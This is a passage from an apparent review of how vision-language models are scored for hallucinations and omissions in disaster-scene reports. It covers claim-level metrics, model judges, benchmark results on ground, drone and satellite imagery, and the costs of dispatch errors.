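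The Grounded Evidence Score (GES) of Diba and colleagues applies this idea to disaster photographs. It starts by splitting the reference caption into small facts and checking them against the image. A language model extracts the claims from the report. Another model, the aligner, then compares each claim with the facts, without seeing the image, and gives it one of three labels:

- *matched*, if the claim states one or more of the facts
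- *contradicted*, if it conflicts with one
- *not in reference*, if it does neither

Ordinary code does the arithmetic. Write *n* for the number of claims, *m* for the matched ones, *r* for the number of reference facts and *h* for the facts that at least one matched claim covers. Then

precision = *m* / *n*  recall = *h* / *r*

GES is the F1 score of these two numbers.

For the flooded street, suppose that the reference has eight facts.

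| Reference fact | Matching claims |
|---|---|
| The street is flooded across its full width | 1 and 2 |
| Two cars are in the water | 3 |
| The cars are about half submerged | 4 |
| Water surrounds a house | 5 |
| The house has a porch | 6 |
| One person is on the porch roof | 7 |
| A power line has fallen | None |
| One of the cars is red | None |

Seven of the ten claims match, so precision is still 0.70. They cover six of the eight facts, so recall is 0.75. The GES is therefore 2 × 0.70 × 0.75 / (0.70 + 0.75), or about 0.72. The GES reflects the report's quality better than a CHAIR score of zero because all three hallucinations and both omissions lower the GES.

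The result still depends on how the report is split into claims. If the first two claims were one sentence, "The street is flooded across its full width", precision would be six out of nine, or 0.67, although the meaning would be the same. A true claim can also lower the score. If the report added that there is a tree in the yard, and the reference didn't mention the tree, precision would fall to 7/11 and the GES to 0.69. Diba and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the strict score as a measure of agreement with the reference, not of visual correctness.

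They also define two variants. The lenient one ignores claims that the reference neither states nor contradicts:

lenient precision = *m* / (*m* + *x*)

where *x* is the number of contradicted claims. The second person contradicts "one person is on the porch roof", but the reference says nothing about an ambulance or a levee. Lenient precision is therefore 7/8, the score rises to 0.81, and the invented ambulance costs nothing. This makes the lenient variant a poor choice for emergency reports. The other variant has a model look at the image and gives credit for extra claims that it finds there. It would accept the tree and should reject the ambulance, provided that the model sees correctly.

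### Giving more weight to what matters

Two of the omissions in this example affect the score equally. If the report added either the power line or the red car, it would match eight of eleven claims and cover seven of eight facts, for a GES of 0.79. However, only the version that mentions the power line could stop a crew from wading into electrified water.

An obvious remedy is to give each fact a weight:

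weighted recall = total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all facts

If the person on the roof and the power line each have a weight of 5 and the other six facts each have a weight of 1, the total is 16. The version with the power line then has a recall of 15/16 (94%), and the version with the red car has a recall of 11/16 (69%). Precision can be weighted the same way, with heavier weights for claims that would do more harm if false. An invented ambulance that stops dispatchers from sending a real one should probably weigh more than an invented second person that leads them to send an extra boat.

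The weights are hard to choose. I made up the 5 for this example, and a weight of 2 would have produced a much smaller gap. Responders would have to set the weights before the test, since developers could otherwise pick ones that suit their model. Different services would also disagree, because a car's colour may be useless to a fire crew but help police find the car. Whatever the weights, a report with a dangerous omission can still get a good average if it has many minor details right.

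Reporting critical errors separately avoids that last problem. Diba and colleagues do something close to this. Separately from GES, they measure the share of claims about casualties or injuries, cause, location or identity, severity, and responder activity that are unsupported. This measure would flag both the ambulance and the levee. But it covers only what a report states, so it would again miss the omitted power line.

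A stricter option is a gate, which sets the whole score to zero if one essential thing is wrong. Diba and colleagues use one for the type of incident. If the model's label differs from the reference label, its explanation earns nothing, however accurate it is. A gate for immediate dangers to life would give the flooded-street report a zero for leaving out the power line. This seems right for a safety test, although readers would learn little from the score about the quality of the rest of the report. It is probably best to publish ordinary precision and recall alongside a count of critical inventions and omissions.

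### Models as judges

Claim-level scoring requires deciding whether each claim is true, and in large tests a language model usually does this. The model's decisions are judged against those of people, who don't always agree with each other. Two experts in disaster images checked a sample of the captions that Diba and colleagues used as references, and agreed on 96.0% of the claims.

In the same project, a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed GPT-5's captions and other annotations, with instructions to change only what was clearly wrong. Human reviewers inspected a small sample of its proposed edits and found that about 70% of the major edits were valid corrections, but fewer than 20% of the moderate ones were. Gemini therefore raised many false alarms, and these figures don't measure how many real errors it missed.

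Smaller models do worse when they have to find the exact words that are wrong. In *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini had a precision of 40% and a recall of 72%. Letting it reason first raised these to 65% and 76%, but even then about a third of the words it flagged were correct.

Papers often report how consistent a judge is with itself, which is easier to measure than whether it is right. In the *CLOSE* check of COCO photos, the two passes of Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same label 81.8% of the time. On the AMBER photos, the two runs agreed 96% of the time, but that figure excludes the 21% of items without a clear verdict from both. Two runs of one model can make the same mistake, so comparisons with existing labels are more informative. In the COCO check, none of 35 objects that people had labelled as present was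 marked absent by both passes. In a smaller check on AMBER, however, of 20 things that the official labels listed as absent, a judge marked 4 as present. If the labels were right, the judge was too lenient, and the paper warns that its hallucination counts may be too low.

Errors are harder to detect when the model writing the report and the model judging it both tend to make them. In the tests with missing airplane engines, ten models from several companies all made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that a writer and a judge could share errors too. If the writer adds an ambulance to a crash report because crash scenes often include one, the judge may make the same mistake. A judge from another company helps only if its errors are different.

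A reference written by a model can cause the same problem even when the judge never sees the image. Suppose GPT-5 leaves the power line out of the reference. Every model that also misses it can still get full recall, while a model that reports it loses precision under the strict GES and gets a lower score. People who check the reference may not catch the omission, because they tend to check whether each claim is true, not whether anything is missing. In the sample that Diba and colleagues had people verify, only 1.3% of caption claims needed changes, which suggests that the references contain few false statements but doesn't show how much they omit.

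Scores against model-written references can also favor text that shares the references' style. Diba and colleagues trained a model on GPT-5's annotations and tested it against references from the same source. On captions, the model beat GPT-5 itself by 9.2 points on ROUGE-L but by only 4.6 on GES, and they attribute part of the ROUGE-L gain to matching the style of the references. Tehrani and colleagues had Llama 3.3-70B write their references from tables of building data, without the images, so those references can't include visible details that the tables leave out.

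### How recent models score

*CapProbe* (2026), from August, tests detailed descriptions of general images by asking many questions about each scene and checking whether the description answers them.

| Model | Date of model | Questions covered | Correct among those covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 36.4% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 73.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 58.3% | 93.4% |
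| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 56.9% | 93.2% |

The newer models leave out much less than GPT-4o did, but the details they include are no more accurate. Their ability to interpret images may still have improved, since a fuller description includes details that are harder to get right. Even so, a dispatcher gets a longer report with about the same error rate, and therefore more errors in total.

High coverage isn't evidence of few hallucinations. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) makes this point about CAPability, another description benchmark, whose judge checks only whether a text mentions a given item. Wordy models mention more items, so they would look more reliable if someone mistook coverage for a hallucination score. *CapProbe* has a similar gap, because an invented ambulance affects the result only if a question is about ambulances.

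The AMBER test in *CLOSE*, from November 2026, fills part of this gap, though for a much smaller model. Both runs of the judge gave the same verdict on 6,062 things in Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions. Of these, 312 were absent from the picture, a hallucination rate of about 5%. The test covered only nouns, so it would not have caught a wrong number of people or a car in the wrong place.

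## Error rates on disaster photographs and satellite images

Most of the scores so far come from pictures of everyday scenes. Disaster images are harder to interpret because smoke, mud and rubble hide objects or change their shape. Responders also need different facts, such as whether a road is passable. Several research groups have built tests from disaster images. Most of these tests score a model's answers to questions, and only a few score text it writes freely, so few of the available error rates are for reports.

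### Questions about photos taken on the ground

Al-Mohannadi and colleagues tested seven models on 4,405 questions about 1,395 photos. Two annotators chose only cluttered disaster scenes. GPT-4o drafted questions and answers, and reviewers corrected wrong answers, dropped trivial questions and added some that GPT-4o had missed. The final set has 2,153 yes-or-no, 1,693 multiple-choice and 559 open questions. GPT-4o also judged the models' answers to the open questions. When people checked 196 of its judgements, they found one mistake.

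The best model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It correctly answered 83% of the open questions and 91% of the yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get half right. Its F1 score on multiple choice was 0.85.

Within these totals, scores varied widely by topic. On yes-or-no questions about damage to buildings and infrastructure, the seven models averaged about 93%. On multiple-choice questions, their average F1 score was 0.90 for the type and severity of the hazard but only 0.63 for details of the water, such as its level on a gauge. On open questions about the people and property exposed to the hazard, which often require counting, the models averaged 58%, and the weakest scored 43%.

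Access was the hardest topic in the yes-or-no format, where models scored between 72% and 84%, and the easiest in the open format, where they averaged 90%. This is probably because the two formats asked for different things. Answering "What is blocking the road?" only requires describing what is visible, while "Can vehicles get through?" requires judgement. The access field of an incident report needs both kinds of answer, so neither score alone would predict how well a model fills it in.

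Some of the errors would have serious consequences in a report. GPT-4o-mini and Pixtral-12B labelled a fire dancer as "on fire". Mistral-Small-3.1-24B misidentified a calm, flooded forest as the aftermath of a wildfire. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered "no" when asked whether a vehicle was under water, although the photo clearly showed a submerged vehicle. Other models underestimated how many lanes a landslide had blocked, or selected contradictory water levels.

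Language priors could explain the errors on the fire dancer and the forest, because flames near a person usually mean an emergency. A model should expect a submerged car in a flood, though, so language priors don't explain the missed vehicle. That error looks more like a failure to make out a partly hidden object. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate kinds of error, so the cases don't show how common each kind is.

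On open questions, the models scored between 35% and 59% for photos from North America, while several got every question right for photos from South Asia. There were only 559 open questions across all regions, and about half of the photos had no known location, so the gap probably reflects which questions happened to fall in each group more than any difference between the regions.

### Danger that isn't there

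A model used to detect emergencies may also report them in harmless pictures. To test for this, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues included photos that resemble disasters, such as fireworks, but they used only 12 photos and 21 questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered all of the yes-or-no questions about these photos correctly, and Pixtral-12B answered 88% correctly. Even a perfect score on 21 independent questions would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%, so this part of the test is too small to show that false alarms are rare.

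A larger test suggests that they are common. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) distinguished hazards, which could cause immediate harm, from anomalies, which are merely out of place. Models tend to confuse the two. The researchers used 610 generated images that contained a hazard, an anomaly, both or neither. They drew equal numbers from the four groups, so half of the test images contained a hazard. Knowing this proportion makes it possible to calculate from precision and recall how often a model flagged a harmless image.

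| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | Harmless images flagged as hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Instructions only | 0.69 | 0.95 | About 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | Step by step | 0.71 | 0.97 | About 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | Four worked examples | 0.80 | 0.90 | About 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Instructions only | 0.77 | 0.89 | About 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Step by step | 0.73 | 0.96 | About 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Four worked examples | 0.82 | 0.88 | About 19% |

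The models missed few hazards but raised many false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem with social media posts, most of which don't show an emergency, than with photos sent to a dispatcher, most of which come from people who have one. If one image in ten showed a hazard, GPT-4.1 with instructions only would still find 95% of the hazards, but only about 20% of its alerts would be correct.

The results are limited because the images were artificial, the annotators were not safety experts, and they excluded images they couldn't agree on. The prompt also described the task as looking for hazards to help first responders, which encourages the models to report some. But dispatch software would probably contain a similar instruction, so this may be a realistic source of false alarms.

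Indukuri and colleagues also used an older set of images from *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025), which pairs each of 100 emergencies with a safe scene that looks similar. In one safe scene, a model mistook ketchup on a person for blood. The worked examples had reduced false alarms on the first set but did poorly on this one, especially with the model Ministral 14B, so a prompt that reduces false alarms on one set of images may fail on another. The plain instructions did best and were significantly more accurate than the prompt Choi and colleagues used.

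### Written descriptions of disaster photos

Diba and colleagues ran the largest test of free-written text, using 38,254 photos of 28 kinds of incident from 75 countries. They compared GPT-5 and other general models with two models of their own, DisasterVLM-4B and DisasterVLM-9B. They made these by fine-tuning (further training) the open model Qwen3.5 on about 1.2 million disaster photos that GPT-5 had annotated.

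Besides writing captions and answering questions, the models had to draw boxes around relevant objects. A box counted as correct if its overlap with a reference box was at least half of the total area the two covered. In a stricter version, the phrase attached to the box also had to match. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Task and measure | GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-9B, untuned | DisasterVLM-4B | DisasterVLM-9B |
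|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, ROUGE-L | 31.3 | 25.3 | 37.8 | 40.5 |
| Captions, GES | 64.8 | 57.8 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Questions, ROUGE-L | 26.5 | 19.2 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| Questions, GES | 63.4 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Type of incident, accuracy | 78.9 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 81.5 |
| Multiple choice, accuracy | 77.7 | 67.4 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| Box placement, F1 | 62.8 | 55.3 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| Box placement with matching phrase, F1 | 55.9 | 48.8 | 54.7 | 59.2 |

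The larger tuned model's captions beat GPT-5's by more on wording (ROUGE-L) than on factual agreement (GES), but comparing the model with its own untuned version is a fairer measure of what training did. Its caption scores rose by 15.3 points on ROUGE-L and 11.6 on GES, so much of the gain was factual. Its scores on questions rose by 25.0 and 7.9 points, so there it mostly learned to phrase its answers like the references. Relying on wording alone can be misleading, since the smaller tuned model's captions beat GPT-5's by 6.4 points on ROUGE-L but scored 2.7 points lower on GES.

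GPT-5's GES of 64.8 came from comparing its captions with reference captions that GPT-5 had also written, under a different and more detailed prompt. The reference captions contain few false claims, so much of the shortfall probably comes from two true descriptions of the same photo mentioning different things. The score therefore doesn't mean that a third of what GPT-5 wrote was false.

Gemini 3.1 Pro audited these annotations, and Diba and colleagues accepted only its major edits, which left in place the few errors that a smaller edit would have fixed. Experts then checked 1,500 photos and found that 0.9% of the incident labels and 2.1% of the answers still needed a minor change.

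Omissions are harder to rule out. GPT-5 based its questions on its own descriptions, so a hazard it overlooked would be missing from both. The tuned models learned from the same source and may miss the same hazards, which would raise their scores. Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, had decided which photos showed a disaster. Photos in which such a model can't recognise the damage are therefore less likely to be in the test, which would make disaster photos look easier than they are.

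About 21% of the questions, or roughly 134,000, are about something that was absent according to GPT-5, such as emergency vehicles at a collapsed building. They could be used to measure invented details much more precisely than 21 questions can, but the main results combine them with all the other questions in one score.

When naming the incident, models recognised floods and wildfires well, and most often confused earthquakes, damaged city buildings and road accidents with one another. A collapsed wall looks much the same whatever caused the collapse. Photos often cannot establish the cause, so some of these mistakes are close to unsupported inferences.

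### Reports from satellite images

Satellite images cover whole neighbourhoods, so reports based on them depend more on totals. Tehrani and colleagues gave five untuned models images from before and after a disaster. In one task the models counted the buildings, and in another they wrote a report, which the researchers compared with a reference. The first column of numbers shows the average difference between each model's count and the true count.

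| Model | Error in building count | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.0 | 1.8 | 16.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.7 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 84.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 78.6 | 3.4 | 19.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 175.6 | 3.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| TEOChat | 248.8 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 86.9 |

TEOChat, a model trained for satellite images, had by far the worst building count but the best score on all three measures of text similarity. The two models that counted best had the lowest text scores. The table shows that a model can write a report that sounds right even if it counts buildings poorly. It doesn't prove that TEOChat's reports contained wrong totals, because counting and writing were separate tasks.

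A report can score well on all three measures and still contain a serious factual error. One of the summaries behind the references lists 51 buildings, of which 18 were affected and 4 destroyed. A report that gave the total as 300 but otherwise matched the reference word for word would lose almost nothing on any of the measures.

Fine-tuning cut Qwen3-VL-8B's average counting error from 175.6 to 25.2 buildings and raised its ROUGE-L score from 17.7 to 41.1. An error of 25 buildings is still large for a village, though it might not matter for a city.

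*DisasterM3* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score reports instead of comparing the wording. The test covers 36 disasters and also uses images from before and after. Experts drafted reference reports and GPT-4o polished them. GPT-4.1 then rated each model's description of the damage from 0 to 5 on several criteria, including factual correctness. On that criterion, GPT-4.1 itself scored 2.54, GPT-4o scored 2.28, and the best untuned model, InternVL3-78B, scored 2.89. These ratings are low, but they don't measure how many of the statements were false.

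In the same test, models chose the number of damaged buildings from five options. The wrong options differed from the right one by 20% or 40%, so if the right answer was 50, the wrong options would be 30, 40, 60 and 70. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4.1 scored 25.5%, GPT-4o scored 24.2%, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored only 34.8%.

Fine-tuning raised the models' scores for the factual correctness of their descriptions, but they still counted damaged buildings poorly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correctness score rose from 1.85 to 4.41, while its counting accuracy went from 34.2% to 34.3%. InternVL3-8B's correctness score rose from 2.09 to 4.32, and its counting accuracy fell from 30.3% to 29.1%. The tuned models may have learned to write what the judge expected, or the descriptions may contain so few exact numbers that poor counting has little effect on their scores.

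Radar can image the ground through the clouds that often cover a disaster area. When Wang and colleagues replaced the second image with a radar image, scores fell on every task, and larger models were not reliably better. Part of this drop may come from how the test was made. When annotators couldn't interpret the radar image, they took the answer from an ordinary image of the same place, so some questions may have been about things the radar image didn't show. The right response to those questions would have been "unknown".

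Newer models still miscount damaged buildings. *DisasterAgent* (Li, Song et al., 2026) ran the same test on three general models from 2026, but asked for a number instead of offering options. On average, Kimi K2.6 was off by 32.6 damaged buildings, Qwen3.5-27B by about 30 and MiniMax-M3 by 26.5. Giving Qwen3.5-27B specialised measuring tools reduced its average error to 19.

These newer models' descriptions scored only 1.30, 1.81 and 1.97 for factual correctness, in the same order. These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4.1's from 2025, because Li and colleagues used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. TEOChat, which both teams tested, scored 1.96 with the old judge and 1.65 with the new one. But even with the same new judge, Kimi K2.6 scored lower than TEOChat, a much smaller and older model.

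### The effect of the prompt

A model's error rate depends partly on the prompt. *Instruct-ICL* (Zarbaft, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on FloodNet, a set of drone photos taken after Hurricane Harvey in 2017. It compared a plain prompt with three methods in which the model first wrote step-by-step instructions without seeing the photo, then followed them. The methods differed in when the model saw similar photos with their correct answers, which was either while writing the instructions, while answering, or at both stages.

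Giving the model examples while it wrote the instructions worked best for most questions. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 92.6% on whether buildings were flooded, and from 90.8% to 95.6% on the overall condition of the scene. Giving it examples only when it answered sometimes led to lower accuracy than the plain prompt, such as 88.1% on the overall condition of the scene.

Some of the improvement came from learning the test's conventions. One photo shows water, but the correct answer is "non-flooded" because the water doesn't reach any houses or roads. A model can't know this rule from the photo, but it could work it out from examples, and its instructions then told it to look for water on streets and around houses. So some of the errors counted against the plain prompt are disagreements about what "flooded" means. Emergency services have conventions of their own, and a model that doesn't know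 them would make the same kind of mistake.

No prompt made the model much better at counting. Its accuracy at counting all the buildings was 26.7% with the plain prompt and at most 31.8% with the others. For counting only flooded or only non-flooded buildings, the corresponding figures were 24.1% and 28.8%. When the model had to rate the density of housing as low, moderate or high, it was right 39.2% of the time with the plain prompt and at most 50% with the others, compared with a third for guessing. In several cases it based its rating on the density of the vegetation instead.

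*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) tested Llama 3.2-11B Vision with seven different prompts on each of 4,971 artificial flood images. A prompt that fixed the form of the answer cut the average error in estimated water depth by a factor of more than 2.7 compared with an unguided prompt. The model attended to much the same parts of the image with both prompts, so the improvement came from how it expressed the answer. This is encouraging for standard forms such as M/ETHANE, but the study used an old model and artificial images.

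Larger models may be less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. When Wang and colleagues tried five versions of their prompts, the scores of larger models varied less, and GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4o.

### Which details go wrong

Across these tests, models do well at recognising what kind of disaster they are looking at and badly at measuring it.

| Detail | Score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
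| Type and severity of hazard, ground photos | F1 of 0.90 | Average of seven | Al-Mohannadi and colleagues |
| Type of disaster, satellite images | 79.6% (guessing: 20%) | GPT-4.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| Whether the scene is flooded, drone photos | 90.8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zarbaft and colleagues |
| Details of the water, ground photos | F1 of 0.63 | Average of seven | Al-Mohannadi and colleagues |
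| People and property exposed, ground photos | 58% | Average of seven | Al-Mohannadi and colleagues |
| Number of buildings, drone photos | 26.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zarbaft and colleagues |
| Number of damaged buildings, satellite images | 25.5% (guessing: 20%) | GPT-4.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| Use of a building, satellite images | Macro-F1 of 30.1% | Qwen3-VL-30B | Tehrani and colleagues |

Most of these scores are not directly comparable, because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess than a number, and a count that is off by one is usually marked wrong. The fairest comparison is within the test by Wang and colleagues, because both of its questions in the table had five options. GPT-4.1 named the disaster correctly about 80% of the time and counted the damaged buildings correctly about 25% of the time, so the question format alone does not explain the difference.

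Other work on images taken from above fits this pattern. On *DisasterBench* (2026), a test that uses drone photos, the specialised model DisasterVL scored 91.9% on classifying the situation but 72.6% overall. The untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.6% overall, and GPT-4o mini scored 64.0%. *FloodVLM-Pix* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing models describe the size of floods inaccurately.

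Models make more errors on some visible hazards than on others. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered at least 96% of yes-or-no questions about fires and wildfires, but only about 86% of those about floods. Floods were also its worst topic on open questions, at 73%. With satellite images, models did better on landslides than on earthquakes, tornadoes and explosions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to landslides happening mostly in the countryside, where there is less to see. If so, models would be least reliable in the most populated places.

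Accuracy is an especially misleading measure of how well models identify a building's use. Tehrani and colleagues sorted buildings into eight groups, such as homes, schools and medical facilities. Qwen3-VL-30B was right 91.0% of the time, but most of the buildings were homes, and its macro-F1 was 30.1%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the eight groups, so medical facilities count as much as homes, which matters to a dispatcher looking for a damaged hospital. After fine-tuning, TEOChat and Qwen3-VL-8B had the same accuracy, 93.3%, but macro-F1 scores of 24.0% and 37.0%.

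The labels for building use come from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and only about 14% of the test buildings had a usable label. The groups of buildings with rare uses are therefore very small, and their scores are uncertain. But models also struggled to decide which of several buildings needed help first, which depends partly on building use. The untuned models were right at most 33.3% of the time, and the best of the tuned models was right 38.1% of the time.

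None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Their most capable closed models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are from 2025. Today's best models would probably score higher, but the results don't show by how much, or whether the gap between recognising and counting has narrowed. The results for the three open models from 2026 suggest that counting doesn't necessarily improve with each generation.

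### From answers to reports

Question-answering accuracy can't measure how often a model omits details from a report, because the question already names the detail to check. A model asked "Has a power line fallen?" only has to answer correctly, but a model writing a report has to mention the line without being prompted. Accuracy can measure invented details only if a question happens to ask about something the model would have invented in a report.

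It also doesn't measure how many reports contain an error. If a report made ten independent claims, each with a 91% chance of being right, only 39% of reports would be free of errors. The real figure could be higher, because a model that writes freely can stick to what is obvious, or lower, because it can add details that nobody asked for. Errors also tend to occur in the same report, since a model that mistakes a fire dancer for a casualty may go on to describe injuries.

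Diba and colleagues' results show that answering multiple-choice questions and writing captions are only loosely connected abilities. Gemma4-4B, a small Google model, scored 75.8% on multiple choice, against 77.7% for GPT-5, but its captions scored 7.2 points lower on GES. Multiple-choice scores alone would therefore make the two models look almost equally good at captioning, where GPT-5 is clearly better.

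The tests of written text also have gaps. Diba and colleagues come closest to measuring what a dispatcher would receive, because they score captions claim by claim. But a caption only describes a scene, and their prompt discouraged the models that wrote the reference captions from guessing at causes and injuries. An incident report has fields for hazards, access and casualties, and these fields push a model to give an answer for each one. To test this effect, researchers would need photos that don't show the answers to some fields, and would have to give models credit for leaving those fields blank.

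## What wrong details do to dispatch and damage decisions

A false detail in a report matters most when it changes what someone does. An invented ambulance is more likely to do that than an invented tree. Only a few experiments have used a model's interpretation of an image to inform a decision. DispatchRAG, the crash-video system from Adhipradhana and colleagues, is the closest of these to real dispatch.

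### From a crash video to a dispatch plan

DispatchRAG works in three stages. GPT-5.4-mini generates a paragraph from the video frames describing the type of collision, the vehicles, the damage and visible hazards such as fire or a person on the ground. A search step then retrieves relevant passages from a set of 19 on Japanese traffic law and emergency care. Finally, Qwen3-32B, a language model that has no access to the video, generates the plan from the paragraph and the passages. The plan sets the urgency, lists which services to send, and gives instructions for people at the scene and for the ambulance crew.

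The opening paragraph must describe only what is visible, because a phrase like "critically injured" could push the later stages towards a high rating whatever the frames showed. This restriction makes the search harder, because a plain description of a dented door shares few words with a medical protocol. To help, a language model rewrites the description as a professional might put it. Searching with the rewritten text found 76% of the rules that the annotators had cited, compared with 73% for the plain description. However, if the opening paragraph includes a pedestrian who wasn't there or leaves one out, the later stages can't check the video to correct it.

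The researchers labelled 500 clips by hand. They compared DispatchRAG with three VLMs that received the frames and the same retrieved rules but wrote the whole plan in one step.

| System | Exact urgency level | Over-triage | Under-triage | Missed ambulances (320 needed) | Needless ambulances (180 clips needed none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DispatchRAG | 47% | 28% | 25% | 62 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35% | 50% | 13% | 25 | 115 |
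| GPT-5.4-mini | 35% | 43% | 22% | 9 | 146 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% | 60% | 17% | 4 | 175 |

Some of DispatchRAG's lead could come from having the annotators' rating criteria. The annotators rated urgency with a guidebook that maps visible cues to the four levels, and DispatchRAG's reasoning model had the same guidebook in its instructions. The paper mentions no guidebook for the other three systems.

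One clip shows a minor collision between a car and a truck that called for only the police. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini both invented something serious (between them, a pedestrian and an overturned truck) and rated the crash too high. GPT-5.4-mini correctly noted that there was no fire or rollover but still sent too much help. Wrong details can explain only two of the three bad decisions. The researchers didn't count invented details across all 500 clips, so we don't know how much of the over-triage they caused.

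### What a missed ambulance costs

Adhipradhana and colleagues call DispatchRAG "the safest and best-balanced method". It was the most accurate at deciding whether to send an ambulance, at 76% compared with 64% to 72% for the other methods. But accuracy gives equal weight to failing to send a needed ambulance and sending an unneeded one, and DispatchRAG missed 19% of the cases that needed an ambulance.

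Suppose that a needless ambulance costs 1 and a missed one costs *k*. The total costs are then

DispatchRAG: 58 + 62*k*
Qwen3-VL-32B: 115 + 25*k*
GPT-5.4-mini: 146 + 9*k*
Gemini 2.5 Flash: 175 + 4*k*

DispatchRAG and Gemini cost the same when 58 + 62*k* = 175 + 4*k*, so *k* is about 2.0. The break-even point is about 1.7 against GPT-5.4-mini and about 1.5 against Qwen3-VL-32B. Above these values, DispatchRAG costs more.

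| System | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DispatchRAG | 120 | 182 | 368 | 678 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 140 | 165 | 240 | 365 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 155 | 164 | 191 | 236 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 179 | 183 | 195 | 215 |
| An ambulance for every crash | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

DispatchRAG is the best of the four systems only if a missed ambulance is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a needless one. Most services would presumably set this ratio, *k*, much higher, because a missed ambulance can lead to a death. But if *k* is above about 3.8, sending an ambulance to every crash is better than relying on any of the four systems, at least on these clips.

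The result also depends on how many crashes need an ambulance. In this test, 64% of the clips showed one that did. If only 10% did, and every system kept its error rates, DispatchRAG's break-even points against the other systems would rise to between 25 and 32. It could then be a sensible choice where most collisions are minor.

DispatchRAG also does more than send fewer ambulances. Cancelling half of Qwen3-VL-32B's ambulances at random would cut the needless ones to about 58 as well, but only about 148 of the needed ones would still go out, compared with DispatchRAG's 258. A fairer test would let each system adjust how readily it sends help. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, show how to do this with written medical cases. If the probability of an emergency is *p*, sending help has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and withholding it has an expected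 cost of *k* × *p*. Sending is therefore cheaper when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

At *k* = 10, the threshold is one in eleven. Yamin and colleagues asked models for *p* and for a decision in separate queries, then calculated which *k* best explained the decisions. The implied value varied between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model. Stating *k* in the prompt shifted the more capable models' decisions in the right direction, though the Claude models shifted less than instructed. Adhipradhana and colleagues tested each system at a single setting. GPT-5.4-mini might have sent far fewer needless ambulances if told *k* was 1, and DispatchRAG might have missed fewer cases that needed an ambulance if told *k* was 10.

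Existing services seem to accept many unnecessary trips. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* reports 78% over-triage and 4.6% under-triage. But giving many patients high priority doesn't guarantee that the most severely injured get it. In *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, dispatchers gave high priority to 85% of severely injured patients and to 89% of the rest. These studies define need differently from DispatchRAG, so their figures can't show whether the system is better or worse than a human dispatcher.

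### Errors of seeing and errors of judgement

Better vision might have removed the invented pedestrian, but it would not have stopped GPT-5.4-mini from overreacting to a crash it had described correctly. DispatchRAG also uses GPT-5.4-mini to look at the frames but has a different model make the decision, so its results help to roughly separate errors of vision from errors of judgement. With the different model deciding, needless ambulances fell from 146 to 58 and missed ones rose from 9 to 62. This suggests that judgement accounts for much of the difference, although the instructions for describing the crash also differed.

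Researchers could run a cleaner test on the existing data by giving the reasoning model the annotators' tags in place of GPT-5.4-mini's paragraph. The tags record the visible facts in every clip, including whether a pedestrian who had been hit got up again. Any of the 62 misses that remained would be errors of judgement.

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, ran a more controlled experiment on construction sites. It used 355 pairs of images that differed in whether a worker stood near an excavator or well clear of it. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of two small models could tell near from far, with AUROCs of 82% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 91% for InternVL3.5-8B. Yet the models called 74% and 100% of the far scenes hazardous. Zhou describes the model's hazard score as

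*S* = *b* + Δ*r* + ε

where *r* is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, *b* is the average score with a far worker, Δ is the average effect of moving the worker closer, and ε is the remaining variation. The model answers "hazard" when *S* is above zero. Both models usually gave the near scene a higher score, so Δ was positive, but *b* was so large that most far scenes also scored above zero. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's hazard rate fell to 11%. The model was reacting mainly to the presence of a worker and an excavator together.

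False alarms in everyday scenes follow a similar pattern. Choi and colleagues tested 17 models, which called 31% to 96% of safe scenes dangerous. In 88% to 98% of the errors, the models recognised what was there but misjudged what it meant. Telling four of the models to answer "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk reduced false alarms but made them miss more emergencies. In effect, the instruction lowered *k* without improving the models' judgement.

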